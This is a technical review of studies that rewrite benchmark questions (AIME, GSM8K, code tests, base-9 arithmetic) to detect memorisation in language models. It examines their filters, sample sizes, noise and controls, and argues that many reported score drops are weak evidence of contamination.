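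All of this assumes that the minimum is taken separately for each question, but the paper is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues introduce the formula as the score "for the original data i", which suggests one minimum per question. But in an appendix they describe the noise score as the minimum accuracy across the three attacks. That could mean scoring the whole set under each attack and keeping the lowest of the three scores. The bias would then be much smaller. For a model with a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly, it would be under 1 point with 500 questions and about 3 points with 30.

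Some of the published results fit the whole-set method better. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 17 of the 30 original AIME 2024 problems, and its noise score is 18 out of 30. If the minimum was per question, the model solved all three noisy versions of 18 problems but only 17 of the originals, with a single attempt at each. Gemma-2-27B solved 31 of the 500 older problems, and its noise score is also 31. Under the per-question method, it would have had to solve all three noisy versions of 31 problems, which would be surprising for such a weak model. The noise score of s1.1-32B on AIME 2024 fits neither method. It is 0.478, which can't be a share of 30 questions but matches 43 out of 90, the plain average over all three kinds of noise.

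The scenario half of the formula doesn't take a minimum, so the worst-of-three rule can't bias it. Even so, o1-preview scored 63.8% in the new scenarios on the older problems, 10.4 points below its original score and a larger drop than in its combined score. The scenario score alone is also better for detecting memorisation, because the noise edits barely disguise the question. A test builder who wants to keep the rule could remove the bias by running each original question four times and scoring those runs with the same formula, averaging the worst of three runs with the fourth.

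### Keeping the questions that models fail

GSM-SEM's strictness filter discards some of the rewrites that all three reference models solve. At the strictest setting, it discards all such rewrites. The table shows the 14 tested models' average drop in accuracy from the original GSM8K questions at each setting.

| Filter setting | GSM8K rewrites | GSM-Symbolic rewrites | GSM-Plus rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
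| None | 2.29 points | 4.02 points | 5.04 points |
| Min | 2.82 | 5.30 | 8.33 |
| Min-med | 3.31 | 6.03 | 10.70 |
| Med | 4.02 | 8.28 | 13.53 |
| Med-max | 5.86 | 11.41 | 16.83 |
| Max | 12.00 | 26.24 | 27.68 |

The paper's abstract highlights a drop rate of about 28% at the strictest setting. With no filter, scores on the same kind of rewrite fall by 5 points.

A filter like this lowers accuracy whatever caused the failures. For example, a benchmark might have 100 questions, of which every model always solves 90 and has an even chance on each of the other 10, so every model scores about 95%. No model has memorised anything, and each rewritten question is exactly as hard as the original. The strictest filter removes all 90 easy rewrites and, on average, one of the hard ones. A newly tested model then scores about 50% on the remaining rewrites, so the filter alone produces a score gap of about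 45 points.

This would matter less if the test builders had filtered the original questions in the same way. Singh and colleagues describe the baseline as the same 100 original questions and mention no matching filter, so the stricter settings appear to compare hard rewrites with a mixture of easy and hard originals. Keeping the reference models out of the test prevents the filter from selecting for one tested model's particular mistakes, but it doesn't solve the problem, because questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too.

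The filter also affects the study's evidence on combined edits. Singh and colleagues argue that changing the story on top of GSM-Plus's own changes amplifies the failures. But scores on the original GSM-Plus questions were already 5.37 points below those on GSM8K, and scores on the unfiltered rewrites were 5.04 points below. Without the filter, the new stories did not make GSM-Plus harder on average. They did make GSM-Symbolic harder, increasing the drop from 2.36 points to 4.02.

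With no filter, 11 of the 14 models did significantly worse (p < 0.05) on the GSM8K rewrites. At the "med" filter setting, used for the main results, all 14 did. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort is one of the three models whose drop was significant only with the filter. Its score fell by 1.42 points without the filter, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and by 2.59 points with it (p = 0.046).

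Other benchmark builders have tried to measure the effect of their own selection. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, consists of items that tricked at least two of five models when its builders collected them. They kept 9% of the candidates that had tricked no model and 95% of those that had tricked four or five. The tested models then scored near chance on the grammar items. The builders also tested them on 541 items left out of the benchmark, and concluded that the low scores came from the deliberate choice of difficult items, not from a general inability to find grammatical errors. This comparison probably overstates the effect of selection, because the 541 items had each tricked at most one model and so were easier than a random sample. Readers of GSM-SEM would still learn a lot from a similar comparison, such as the models' scores on the rewrites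 that the filter threw away.

A filter that selects questions models fail can also select faulty ones. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied a method that removes test items a chosen model finds easy. The remaining items were harder, but human annotators disagreed on a disproportionate number of them, so some may have had no clear answer. Similarly, a rewrite whose old answer is now wrong would usually survive GSM-SEM's filter, because models that solve it correctly don't match the answer key. Human reviewers rejected about 28 of the GSM8K rewrites that had passed the automatic checks. If all 28 had survived the strictest filter, they would have made up about a fifth of that set (28 of 139) before the reviewers removed them.

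### Harder wording

Even with no filter, models scored an average of 2.29 points lower on the GSM8K rewrites than on the originals, and harder wording may account for part of that gap. Singh and colleagues manually examined original questions for which models reliably solved some rewrites while most models failed others. A memorised answer would be the same for every rewrite of a question, so differences in how models do on those rewrites probably have more to do with their wording.

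Questions that mixed cents and dollars led models to change the scale of a sum, for instance by treating $1,200 as $12.00. Models also found "twice the previous interval until the third" harder than a plain list of the numbers, and often doubled or halved at the wrong step. Both wordings might well confuse a person too. In another case, models counted spoons already used for cooking as available for setting the table. Singh and colleagues think a small change in the story made the models use a solution meant for a different kind of problem. If so, a model that follows templates could make this mistake without ever having seen the original question.

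### Thirty questions and one attempt

Each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 percentage points. If p is a model's accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar questions and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from p. For a model at 50% on 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points, so a score from about 32% to 68% would be unremarkable. With 500 questions, it is 2.2 points.

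This error has two parts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. If question i has solve probability pᵢ, and p is the average over all questions, then:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The average on the right is the prediction noise, and the variance is the data noise. A model has only data noise if it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, and only prediction noise if it has a 50% chance of solving each one.

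Comparing each question with its own rewrite removes most of the data noise, because a hard original is matched with a hard rewrite. Both scores still contain prediction noise. Suppose the edits don't affect pᵢ, the model's chance of answering question i correctly. If the tester takes k samples of each version of n questions, the standard error of the score gap is √(2v/(nk)), where v is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For 30 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, the standard error is 12.9 points with one sample, 5.8 points with five and 1.8 points with 50. With only one sample of each version, the score could therefore easily fall by 10 points even if the edits had no effect.

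Averaging several answers to each question can greatly strengthen the evidence from a comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. In one comparison on matched questions, two models differed by 1.7 standard errors (weak evidence) with one answer per question, and by 3.5 (strong evidence) after averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

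Huang and colleagues ran each question once, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0.7 its answers can vary a lot between runs. Singh and colleagues ran each question at least five times, but at a temperature of 0.01. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the extra runs add little information. Their method is a reasonable test of whether the model's most likely answer is right, but it doesn't measure the model's solve probability. A model that would be right on 55% of samples at a higher temperature and one that would be right on 95% could both score 5 out of 5.

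Extra rewrites of the same question add less information than the same number of new questions would. If a model gets the seven rewrites of a question either all right or all wrong, the 685 GSM8K rewrites contain little more information than the 100 originals. Singh and colleagues sensibly average the results within each original question first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, handles the same problem by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

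The same paper includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. A rewriting study could easily do the same by running the original questions twice. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point gap between the original and rewritten questions is not evidence of memorisation.

### Gaps that cancel out

A score gap near zero can also mislead, because a model may do worse on some rewrites and better on others. Suppose its solve probability falls by 0.5 on ten questions it had memorised and rises by 0.5 on ten others whose rewrites are clearer. Its score stays the same, although the edits changed its performance on 20 questions.

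*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure that avoids this cancelling, for a related problem. Some researchers try to make a contaminated model behave as it would have without contamination by changing how it chooses each word. They judge such a treatment by comparing the treated model's accuracy with that of a clean model, which is the same model before it trained on the test questions. If the treatment left the solve probability too high on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half, there would be no gap in accuracy, even though the solve probability had not been restored on any question.

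Their measure, SA-PPG (the stratified aggregate of per-question probability gaps), works as follows:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question from both models, and use the share of correct responses as the solve probability.
2. Subtract the clean model's solve probability from the treated model's on each question, and drop the minus sign from any negative result.
3. Sort the questions into 50 equal bands by the clean model's solve probability (0 to 0.02, 0.02 to 0.04 and so on).
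4. Average the differences within each band, then average over all bands that contain any questions.

Whether a treatment appears to work can depend on the measure. Hou and colleagues contaminated Llama-2, an open model from Meta, with GSM8K test questions and tried a treatment called LNE-blocking. By the old measure, the gap from the clean model shrank from 0.3192 to 0.0235, seemingly an almost perfect repair. With 50 samples per question, solve probabilities were still too high on some questions, which added 0.1043 to the average, and too low on others, which took away 0.0836. Subtracting one from the other leaves a gap of 0.0207, but adding them gives 0.1879. After sorting into bands, SA-PPG was 0.2932 for the treated model, only slightly better than the 0.3261 for the untreated one.

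The bands are there because the clean model could solve few of the questions reliably. It was never right on nearly a quarter of them. A useless treatment that made the contaminated model fail every question would therefore match the clean model exactly on that quarter and come close on many others. Without bands, the useless treatment's error would be 0.2190, better than the untreated model's 0.3793. With bands, it rises to 0.4903, the worst result of all. However, a band of two questions counts as much as a band of 200, so a few questions can have a large effect on the result.

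The same calculation would work for rewritten questions, with the original and rewritten versions replacing the clean and treated models. A tester would need to allow for noise, which doesn't cancel out because the calculation ignores whether each difference is positive or negative. When Hou and colleagues sampled the same clean model twice, with one response per question each time, the two results differed by an average of 0.190 per question. With 50 responses per question, they still differed by 0.041. An average difference of 0.041 between originals and rewrites would therefore be no evidence that the edits had any effect.

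Sorting questions by solve probability could also show a tester where to look for memorisation. Hou and colleagues found that a contaminated model's sampled responses to leaked questions stayed close to its most likely response, while its responses to other questions varied more. A model that has stored a correct answer probably gives it nearly every time, so memorised questions should mostly be in the top bands, along with questions that are simply easy for the model.

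The tester should use one batch of samples to sort the questions and a fresh batch to measure the fall in score. Otherwise, chance alone produces a fall. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and the tester keeps only those it got right on the first attempt, it will get about half of them wrong on the next attempt, even if the wording is unchanged. For the same reason, the number of questions that went from right to wrong after rewriting, which Singh and colleagues also report, should be compared with the same count from two runs on the original questions.

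## What the answer-preserving tests found

Models usually score a little lower after a semi-factual edit. In ThinkBench, the average accuracy of 16 models fell by 7.3 points on the older problems of AIME-500, but by only 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Huang and colleagues report the mathematics declines in relative terms, as 24.9% on AIME-500 and 11.8% on AIME 2024.

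The table shows the results for the new scenarios separately from the combined score, which also counts the noise edits.

| Model | AIME-500: original | Combined score | New scenarios only | AIME 2024: original | Combined score | New scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92.2% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
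| o1-mini | 86.4% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| o1-preview | 74.2% | 65.9% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.4% | 31.8% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 19.7% | 20.4% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 42.5% | 35.2% | 34.1% | 27.5% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

On the older problems, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each lost between 8 and 9.2 points on the combined score. GPT-4o started much lower, so its relative gap is about three times as large (29.1%, against 9.5% for o3-mini and 10.0% for DeepSeek-R1). On AIME 2024, GPT-4o went from four questions solved to three, and o1-mini went from 17 to 18.

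The models differed widely in ways the combined score doesn't show. Llama-3.1-70B lost 18 points to the new scenarios and only about 3 to the noise, while s1.1-32B, a small open model, lost 10 points to the scenarios and 26 to the noise. A few stray characters shouldn't stop a model from recalling a stored answer, so most of s1.1-32B's drop probably has nothing to do with memorisation.

### Whether the older problems had leaked

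Huang and colleagues argue that the larger drop on AIME-500 is evidence of leakage. Its problems date from 1983 to 2023 and were on the web long before developers trained most of these models, while the 2024 exam was new. If no model had seen either set, rewriting should lower scores on both by about the same amount. AIME 2024 is a sensible control for harder wording, but it works only if the two sets are alike in everything except exposure.

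A similar contrast prompted the study. Huang and colleagues write in their introduction, citing OpenAI, that o1 scored 0.74 on the 1983–2023 exams but only 0.50 on the 2024 exam. But OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives no score for the earlier years. It reports 74.4% for o1 and 44.6% for o1-preview on the 2024 exam. The figures of 0.74 and 0.50 instead match ThinkBench's own results for o1-preview. So one run of o1-preview did show the contrast, but the full o1 did as well on the 2024 exam as o1-preview did on the earlier ones. If o1's training data ended in 2023, as Huang and colleagues say, it got that score without having seen the exam.

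They also considered whether the 2024 exam was simply harder. It was not harder for the median contestant, who solved 5.0 of the 15 problems in 2024, compared with 4.81 in earlier years. But AIME problems get roughly harder from first to last, so a median of five mostly reflects the easier early problems. o1-preview solved 74% of the old problems, or about 11 out of 15. Whether it gets 11 or 8 depends on the middle and later problems, which the median contestant does not solve.

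After the change of scenario, the 16 models still scored an average of 8.5 points higher on the old problems than on the 2024 ones, down from 15.0 points. For o1-preview, the difference fell from 24.2 points to 13.8. More than half of the advantage remained, either because the old problems are easier or because the models recognised many of them in their new scenarios. We can't tell which from these scores.

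Sample size is a bigger problem. Across 480 attempts, the 16 models got 132 answers right on the original AIME 2024 problems and 123 right in the new scenarios, a loss of 9. If they had lost the same share of their correct answers as on AIME-500, about 20%, the loss would have been 26. The difference between those losses is not clear once we allow for chance. With one attempt at each version, and assuming that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages about 0.1, sampling noise alone gives the loss a standard error of about 10 answers. The true uncertainty is larger because all 16 models faced the same 30 rewrites, and an unusually clear or confusing rewrite would affect many of them at once.

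The pattern is even weaker for individual models. Huang and colleagues say that o3-mini shows a larger gap on the old problems, which is true of the combined score. But in the new scenarios alone, o3-mini lost more on AIME 2024 (10 points) than on AIME-500 (7.4 points).

One of their side experiments handles sampling noise much better. They drew 256 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and took the most common one. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 46.4% on AIME-500 and from five correct answers to four on AIME 2024. They then had each of four scoring models pick the best of the 256 answers. Accuracy on AIME-500 fell by between 5.4 and 8.2 points, while the AIME 2024 results changed by at most one question. At least for this model, the drop on the older AIME-500 problems is therefore not due to random variation between single runs. However, the control, AIME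 2024, still has only 30 questions.

Faulty rewrites could also produce a larger drop on the old problems. The human reviewers checked only the AIME 2024 rewrites, where the drop was small, and nobody reports checking the rewrites of the 500 older problems. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three other automatic rewriting methods and found wrong reference answers for 5% to 13% of rewritten GSM8K questions and 13% to 20% of rewritten questions from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

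The ThinkBench scores put a rough limit on how much wrong answers in the rewrites can explain. If a fraction f of the rewrites had wrong answers, spread evenly over the questions, every model would lose about the same fraction f of its score. o3-mini lost 8% of its score in the new scenarios, so f can't be much above 8%. Errors at that rate could account for all of o3-mini's drop and most of DeepSeek-R1's 11% drop, but not Llama-3.1-70B's 42% drop. Llama-3.1-70B may have memorised old problems, or it may just be bad at following a competition problem set in a story.

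The argument also depends on the models having seen the old problems but not the 2024 exam, and Huang and colleagues give a training cutoff only for o1. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1-32B came out in early 2025, about a year after the exam, so they could have trained on it. These three lost 6 of their 63 correct answers when the scenario changed, and the other 13 models lost 3 of 69. We would expect a difference in this direction if the 2024 exam had leaked into the training data, but a difference of three answers is far too small to support a conclusion.

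*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the 2024 exam. It tests models on mathematics competitions soon after each one takes place, and it compares their scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if a contestant at the 90th percentile solved 10 problems in 2024 and 9 in 2025, a model that solves 9 of the 2025 problems should solve about 10 of the 2024 ones. A much higher 2024 score suggests that the model had already seen that year's problems.

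Many models scored above this human line on AIME 2024, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40%. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data. The adjustment assumes that models and people find the same problems hard, which is only roughly true. Balunovic and colleagues also found 8 of the 2025 exam's problems online in a similar form. That would tend to hide contamination of the 2024 exam, though they think those problems were too easy to matter much.

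This badly weakens AIME 2024 as a control. If several of ThinkBench's models had seen it, the small drop there doesn't show how rewriting affects models that haven't seen the problems. The drop may be small because these rewrites do little to stop a model from recognising a problem, which is easy to believe when the equation stays the same.

Whether a model can reproduce a question is a more direct measure of exposure than the question's age. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical exam questions, and every model did better on the multiple-choice questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. The difference grew to 14.5 points when the researchers withheld the answer options. Not all of this is necessarily memorisation, because questions that a model can reconstruct may also be more standard and therefore easier. Still, separating the questions a model can reproduce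 from those it can't would improve a rewriting study. If leakage causes the drop after rewriting, the drop should be concentrated in the questions the model can reproduce.

### New stories for school arithmetic

GSM-SEM, the rewritten GSM8K, compares different kinds of edit, but it doesn't compare old questions with new ones. Singh and colleagues tested plain paraphrases, new stories, and new stories added to questions from GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, which had already changed numbers or operations. The table gives drops from the original GSM8K score at the "med" filter setting. The 14 "models" are 12 distinct models, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were each tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

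| Questions | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.2 points | Grok 3 (gained 1.0) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 |
| New stories | 4.0 | GPT-5, medium effort, 2.6 | Llama-3.1-405B, 6.8 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.5 | GPT-5.1, medium effort, 5.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new stories | 8.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.7 | GPT-5.1, medium effort, 11.8 |
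| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | Grok 3, 3.8 | Llama 4 Scout, 6.9 |
| GSM-Plus with new stories | 13.5 | GPT-5, medium effort, 9.1 | GPT-5.1, minimal effort, 18.5 |

None of the 14 drops on paraphrased questions was statistically significant, which may be the most informative result. A model that had stored only the exact wording of GSM8K questions should do badly on paraphrases, so these models seem to rely very little on exact wording. They could still be recognising the questions, because a paraphrase keeps all the names, numbers and events.

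Scores fell more on new stories than on paraphrases, but part of the difference comes from the strictness filter, which Singh and colleagues describe as a step for their own rewrites but not for the paraphrases. Without the filter, scores fell 2.3 points on the new stories, about one point more than on the paraphrases.

Newer models did not do better. GPT-5.1 at medium effort lost 4.5 points on the new stories, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. On GSM-Plus with new stories, it lost 18.4 points, compared with 9.1 for GPT-5. Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5 but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. On average across all the models, those built for reasoning had only a marginal advantage. If memorisation caused these drops, GPT-5.1 must have memorised more than GPT-5. That is possible, but Singh and colleagues also noticed that models in the GPT-5 family tend to overcomplicate simple questions,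 which would lower their scores even without memorisation.

Accuracy was generally higher on rewrites that shared more words with the original question. A model that recognises questions would show this pattern, but so would one that has memorised nothing, if the rewrites that change the most words are also the most likely to become confusing.

Singh and colleagues also applied their pipeline to three other datasets of different ages, using two models.

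| Dataset | Released | Llama 4 Scout: original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (schedule puzzles) | 2022 | 100.0% → 95.1% | 99.2% → 94.2% |
| LogicBench (logic questions) | mid-2024 | 92.8% → 92.3% | 85.0% → 87.6% |
| NLR-BIRD (describing tables in words) | November 2025 | 95.9% → 98.9% | 95.8% → 98.5% |

Scores fell by about 5 points on the oldest dataset, hardly changed on the middle one and rose by about 3 points on the newest. Singh and colleagues suggest that models had the most chance to memorise the oldest dataset and almost none to memorise the newest. The results fit that explanation, but the datasets differ in far more than age. A drop of 5 points on the schedule puzzles is about 12 questions out of 245, and the one rewritten puzzle they print from this set has no correct option. A dozen rewrites with the same fault would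 produce the whole drop. Singh and colleagues describe human review only for the arithmetic sets.

The rise on NLR-BIRD is also odd if the rewrites are as hard as the originals. Lack of exposure to the original questions would explain unchanged scores, but not higher ones. The rewriting may have made these questions easier, perhaps because the language model that rewrote them made them tidier. The resulting gain could hide a small drop in scores caused by memorisation.

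### Rewrites that became harder, easier or wrong

Rewriting the arithmetic questions also changed their difficulty. Besides the confusing wordings described earlier, Singh and colleagues found errors caused by new wording that gives a quantity through a percentage or a relation instead of stating it. Models then tended to lose track of a condition at the last step.

Singh and colleagues' example, the pair of rewrites that give a shopper's change as $11 or as 1%, has a second problem because the two versions have different answers when read literally. In the direct version, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys 4 packets of crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so he bought 1,100 − 11 − 1 = 1,088 pretzels. In the indirect version, Priya "spent $1100", bought 4 fruit baskets at 25 cents each and some vegetable baskets at 100 cents each, and got 1% of her money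 back as change. If she really spent $1,100, the change is on top of that, and she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets. Singh and colleagues treat this as a harder version of the same sum, so a model that answers 1,099 gets no credit.

Rewriting can also remove an ambiguity, as it did in the question about Watson's earnings in April. The expected answer is four weeks' pay, or $3,200. A model that counted April as 30 days, which is a fair reading, would get about $3,430 on the original and be marked wrong. It would get $3,200 on the rewrite, so its score would rise without any change in its arithmetic.

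Singh and colleagues also saw models make the same mistake each time at a temperature of 0. So particular wordings, such as a mixture of cents and dollars, seem to cause particular mistakes, which is a weakness in a model that people rely on for arithmetic. But a model can have this weakness whether or not it has seen GSM8K.

The study's best evidence of memorisation comes from faulty rewrites. During quality checks, Singh and colleagues found rewrites that had accidentally changed the numbers in a question. Models sometimes still gave the original answer, as Llama 4 Maverick did with the peach-drink question described earlier.

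That response opens with a compact solution ending in four hash signs and the number 14, the format GSM8K's published solutions use for final answers. The model then starts again and works at length from the new figure of 60%, correctly finding 9 litres of water in the 15 litres of peach drink. It never finishes this calculation, and after several more attempts to restart, it gives 14. The hash signs and the old fraction of two-thirds are hard to explain unless the model had learned the opening solution, or one very like it.

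Singh and colleagues print one such case and don't count the others. They also removed the faulty rewrites from the released sets, so this behaviour doesn't contribute to the average drop of 4.0 points. Counting how often each model gave the old answer to a faulty rewrite, and how often it gave the new correct one, would have been more informative about memorisation than the score gap is.

### Studies from the second half of 2026

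*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) applied rewriting to computer code. Software projects contain tests, which are short functions that run part of the program and check that the result equals an expected value. RepoReasoner hides the expected value and asks a model to predict it. Its 858 questions come from 14 Python projects, and answering one usually requires following the program through several files.

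To make a new version, a language-model tool changes the test's input values and writes a new expected value. It then runs the test and, if it fails, uses the error message to correct the expected value, repeating this until the test passes. Running the code guarantees a correct answer, a guarantee that neither ThinkBench nor GSM-SEM can offer. Strictly speaking, these are counterfactual edits because the answer changes, although Wang and colleagues call the new version "logically identical" because the program doesn't change.

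The study tested seven models in two conditions. The model received the files that the test actually uses in one condition and the files that a keyword search returned in the other.

| Model | Files the test uses: original accuracy | Score gap | Files from a search: original accuracy | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 8.8 points | 36.0% | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 3.0 | 34.1% | −0.5 |
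| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 6.0 | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% | 7.8 | 54.1% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 4.0 | 53.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 4.4 | 50.7% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 4.1 | 58.5% | 1.3 |
| Average | 58.3% | 5.4 | 46.8% | 1.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the first condition that all seven models rely partly on memorisation, but the second condition makes this doubtful. A model that has memorised an expected value doesn't need the files to produce it, so its advantage on the original tests should remain when some of the files are missing. But the average advantage fell from 5.4 points to 1.2. The files might help a model recall what it has memorised, but it is given the test function, with all its names, in both conditions.

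A simpler explanation is that the rewritten questions are harder. The rewriting tool's instructions are to design "a more complex test case" and to consider edge cases and different types of data. In the example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate memorisation, the original input is valid, but the new one contains invalid attributes that the program should reject, and the models fail to notice them. If more complex inputs were the cause, scores would fall mainly when the model has the code to work through, as they do in the table.

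In the September study that found so many wrong answer keys, Zhou and colleagues tried to remove all faulty rewrites. Their method translates each rewritten problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keeps the problem only if a program can prove the answer. It also produces new answers where the numbers change. Only 59% of MATH problems passed.

Even with these checks, the results were mixed. Many models, especially small ones, did worse on the rewritten problems. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest of five difficulty levels and about 10 to 12 points on the next two. Other models improved, often because the rewrite had clarified a condition or removed the need for a diagram. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a rewrite changed the wording or the numbers and how much accuracy fell. If models were matching questions against stored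 text, one would expect bigger changes to lower accuracy more.

*MemoReason* (2026), also from September, replaces the names in a document with fictitious ones, asks questions that require reasoning about the text, and separates those questions by whether the edit changes the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the changes in nine models' scores ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose answer changed. The two groups contain different questions, so difficulty may explain some of this, but models that recognise a text and recall what they know about it would be expected to show the same pattern.

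The newest model tested in ThinkBench, GSM-SEM, RepoReasoner or *RePro* is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, so the score gaps in all four come from models that are at least a year old. *RePro* tested only open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

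## Rewrites that change numbers or rules, and so the answer

A test set made with counterfactual edits can need thousands of new answers. For school arithmetic, builders often generate them from templates. They replace the numbers in a question and its worked solution with variables, give each variable a range, and add conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. The baker question becomes t trays of r rolls with s sold, the answer becomes t × r − s, and a program can generate as many new versions as needed. Programs can also compute answers when a rule changes, for example when a sum is done in another number base. For logic puzzles, a solver (a program that searches through every possible case) can find the new answer and confirm that there is only one.

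Edits to competition mathematics problems are harder to automate, because a new number can rule out the old method. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students edited problems and solved the new versions. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the annotators'.

### What a returned old answer shows

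Suppose a model gets the question about trays of 14 wrong. If it works problems out but sometimes slips, its wrong answers will be scattered, and perhaps 2% of them will be 26, the answer to the original question. The recogniser from the earlier table of four models would give 26 nearly every time. A wrong answer of 26 is therefore about 50 times as likely from a recogniser as from a model that slipped. Researchers can also count old answers without working out the new one, as long as they know the answer has changed.

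A model may give the old answer without having memorized it. It may have missed the edit, as a careless person might, and worked out the answer to the original problem. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is the old answer. When an edit changes a rule, anyone who ignores the new rule will arrive at the old answer, whether or not they have seen the question before.

### Altered rules in 2023

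In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the questions and changed the rules for answering them. They describe a task as a function f_w from inputs to outputs, where the "world" w is the set of conditions that apply. In ordinary arithmetic, w includes the assumption that numbers are in base 10. A model with a general method for addition should still add correctly when w changes to base 9, where the digits stop at 8. For example, 35 + 26 is 61 in base 10. In base 9, 5 + 6 is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 62.

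A model might fail such a question because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a "counterfactual comprehension check", a separate, much easier question about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, so a model had to know that 20 follows 18. The table gives some results for GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
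|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Reversed rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

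GPT-4 did little better on the chess questions than guessing, which would get half of them right. It therefore had almost no ability to judge openings from the altered position, even though it could always say where the knights and bishops stood. In base 9, misunderstanding the rule a tenth of the time would lower accuracy to about 88%, so it doesn't explain the drop to 38.6%.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the gap. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses. If only difficulty mattered, base 16 should have had the lowest score of the four, because it needs six extra digits, written as letters.

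This is weaker evidence of memorised answers. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have seen every sum. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still added those correctly 83.4% of the time in base 10, against 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the slow fall in the base-10 score as numbers get longer as an effect of memorisation. GPT-4 more likely used a well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 than a stored table of sums, so it looks more like the template-follower than the recogniser.

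Worked examples also closed much of the gap. One example raised GPT-4's base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but GPT-4 could evidently do most of the base-9 task and had failed to do so without examples. All the models in the study date from early 2023 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the comprehension check is still a good idea.

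### GSM-Symbolic and the argument over its statistics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They reviewed ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

The last column of the table below shows how many standard deviations the original score is above the average of the 50 scores on rewritten questions.

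| Model | Original 100 questions | Average of 50 rewritten sets | Standard deviation between sets | Original's distance above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
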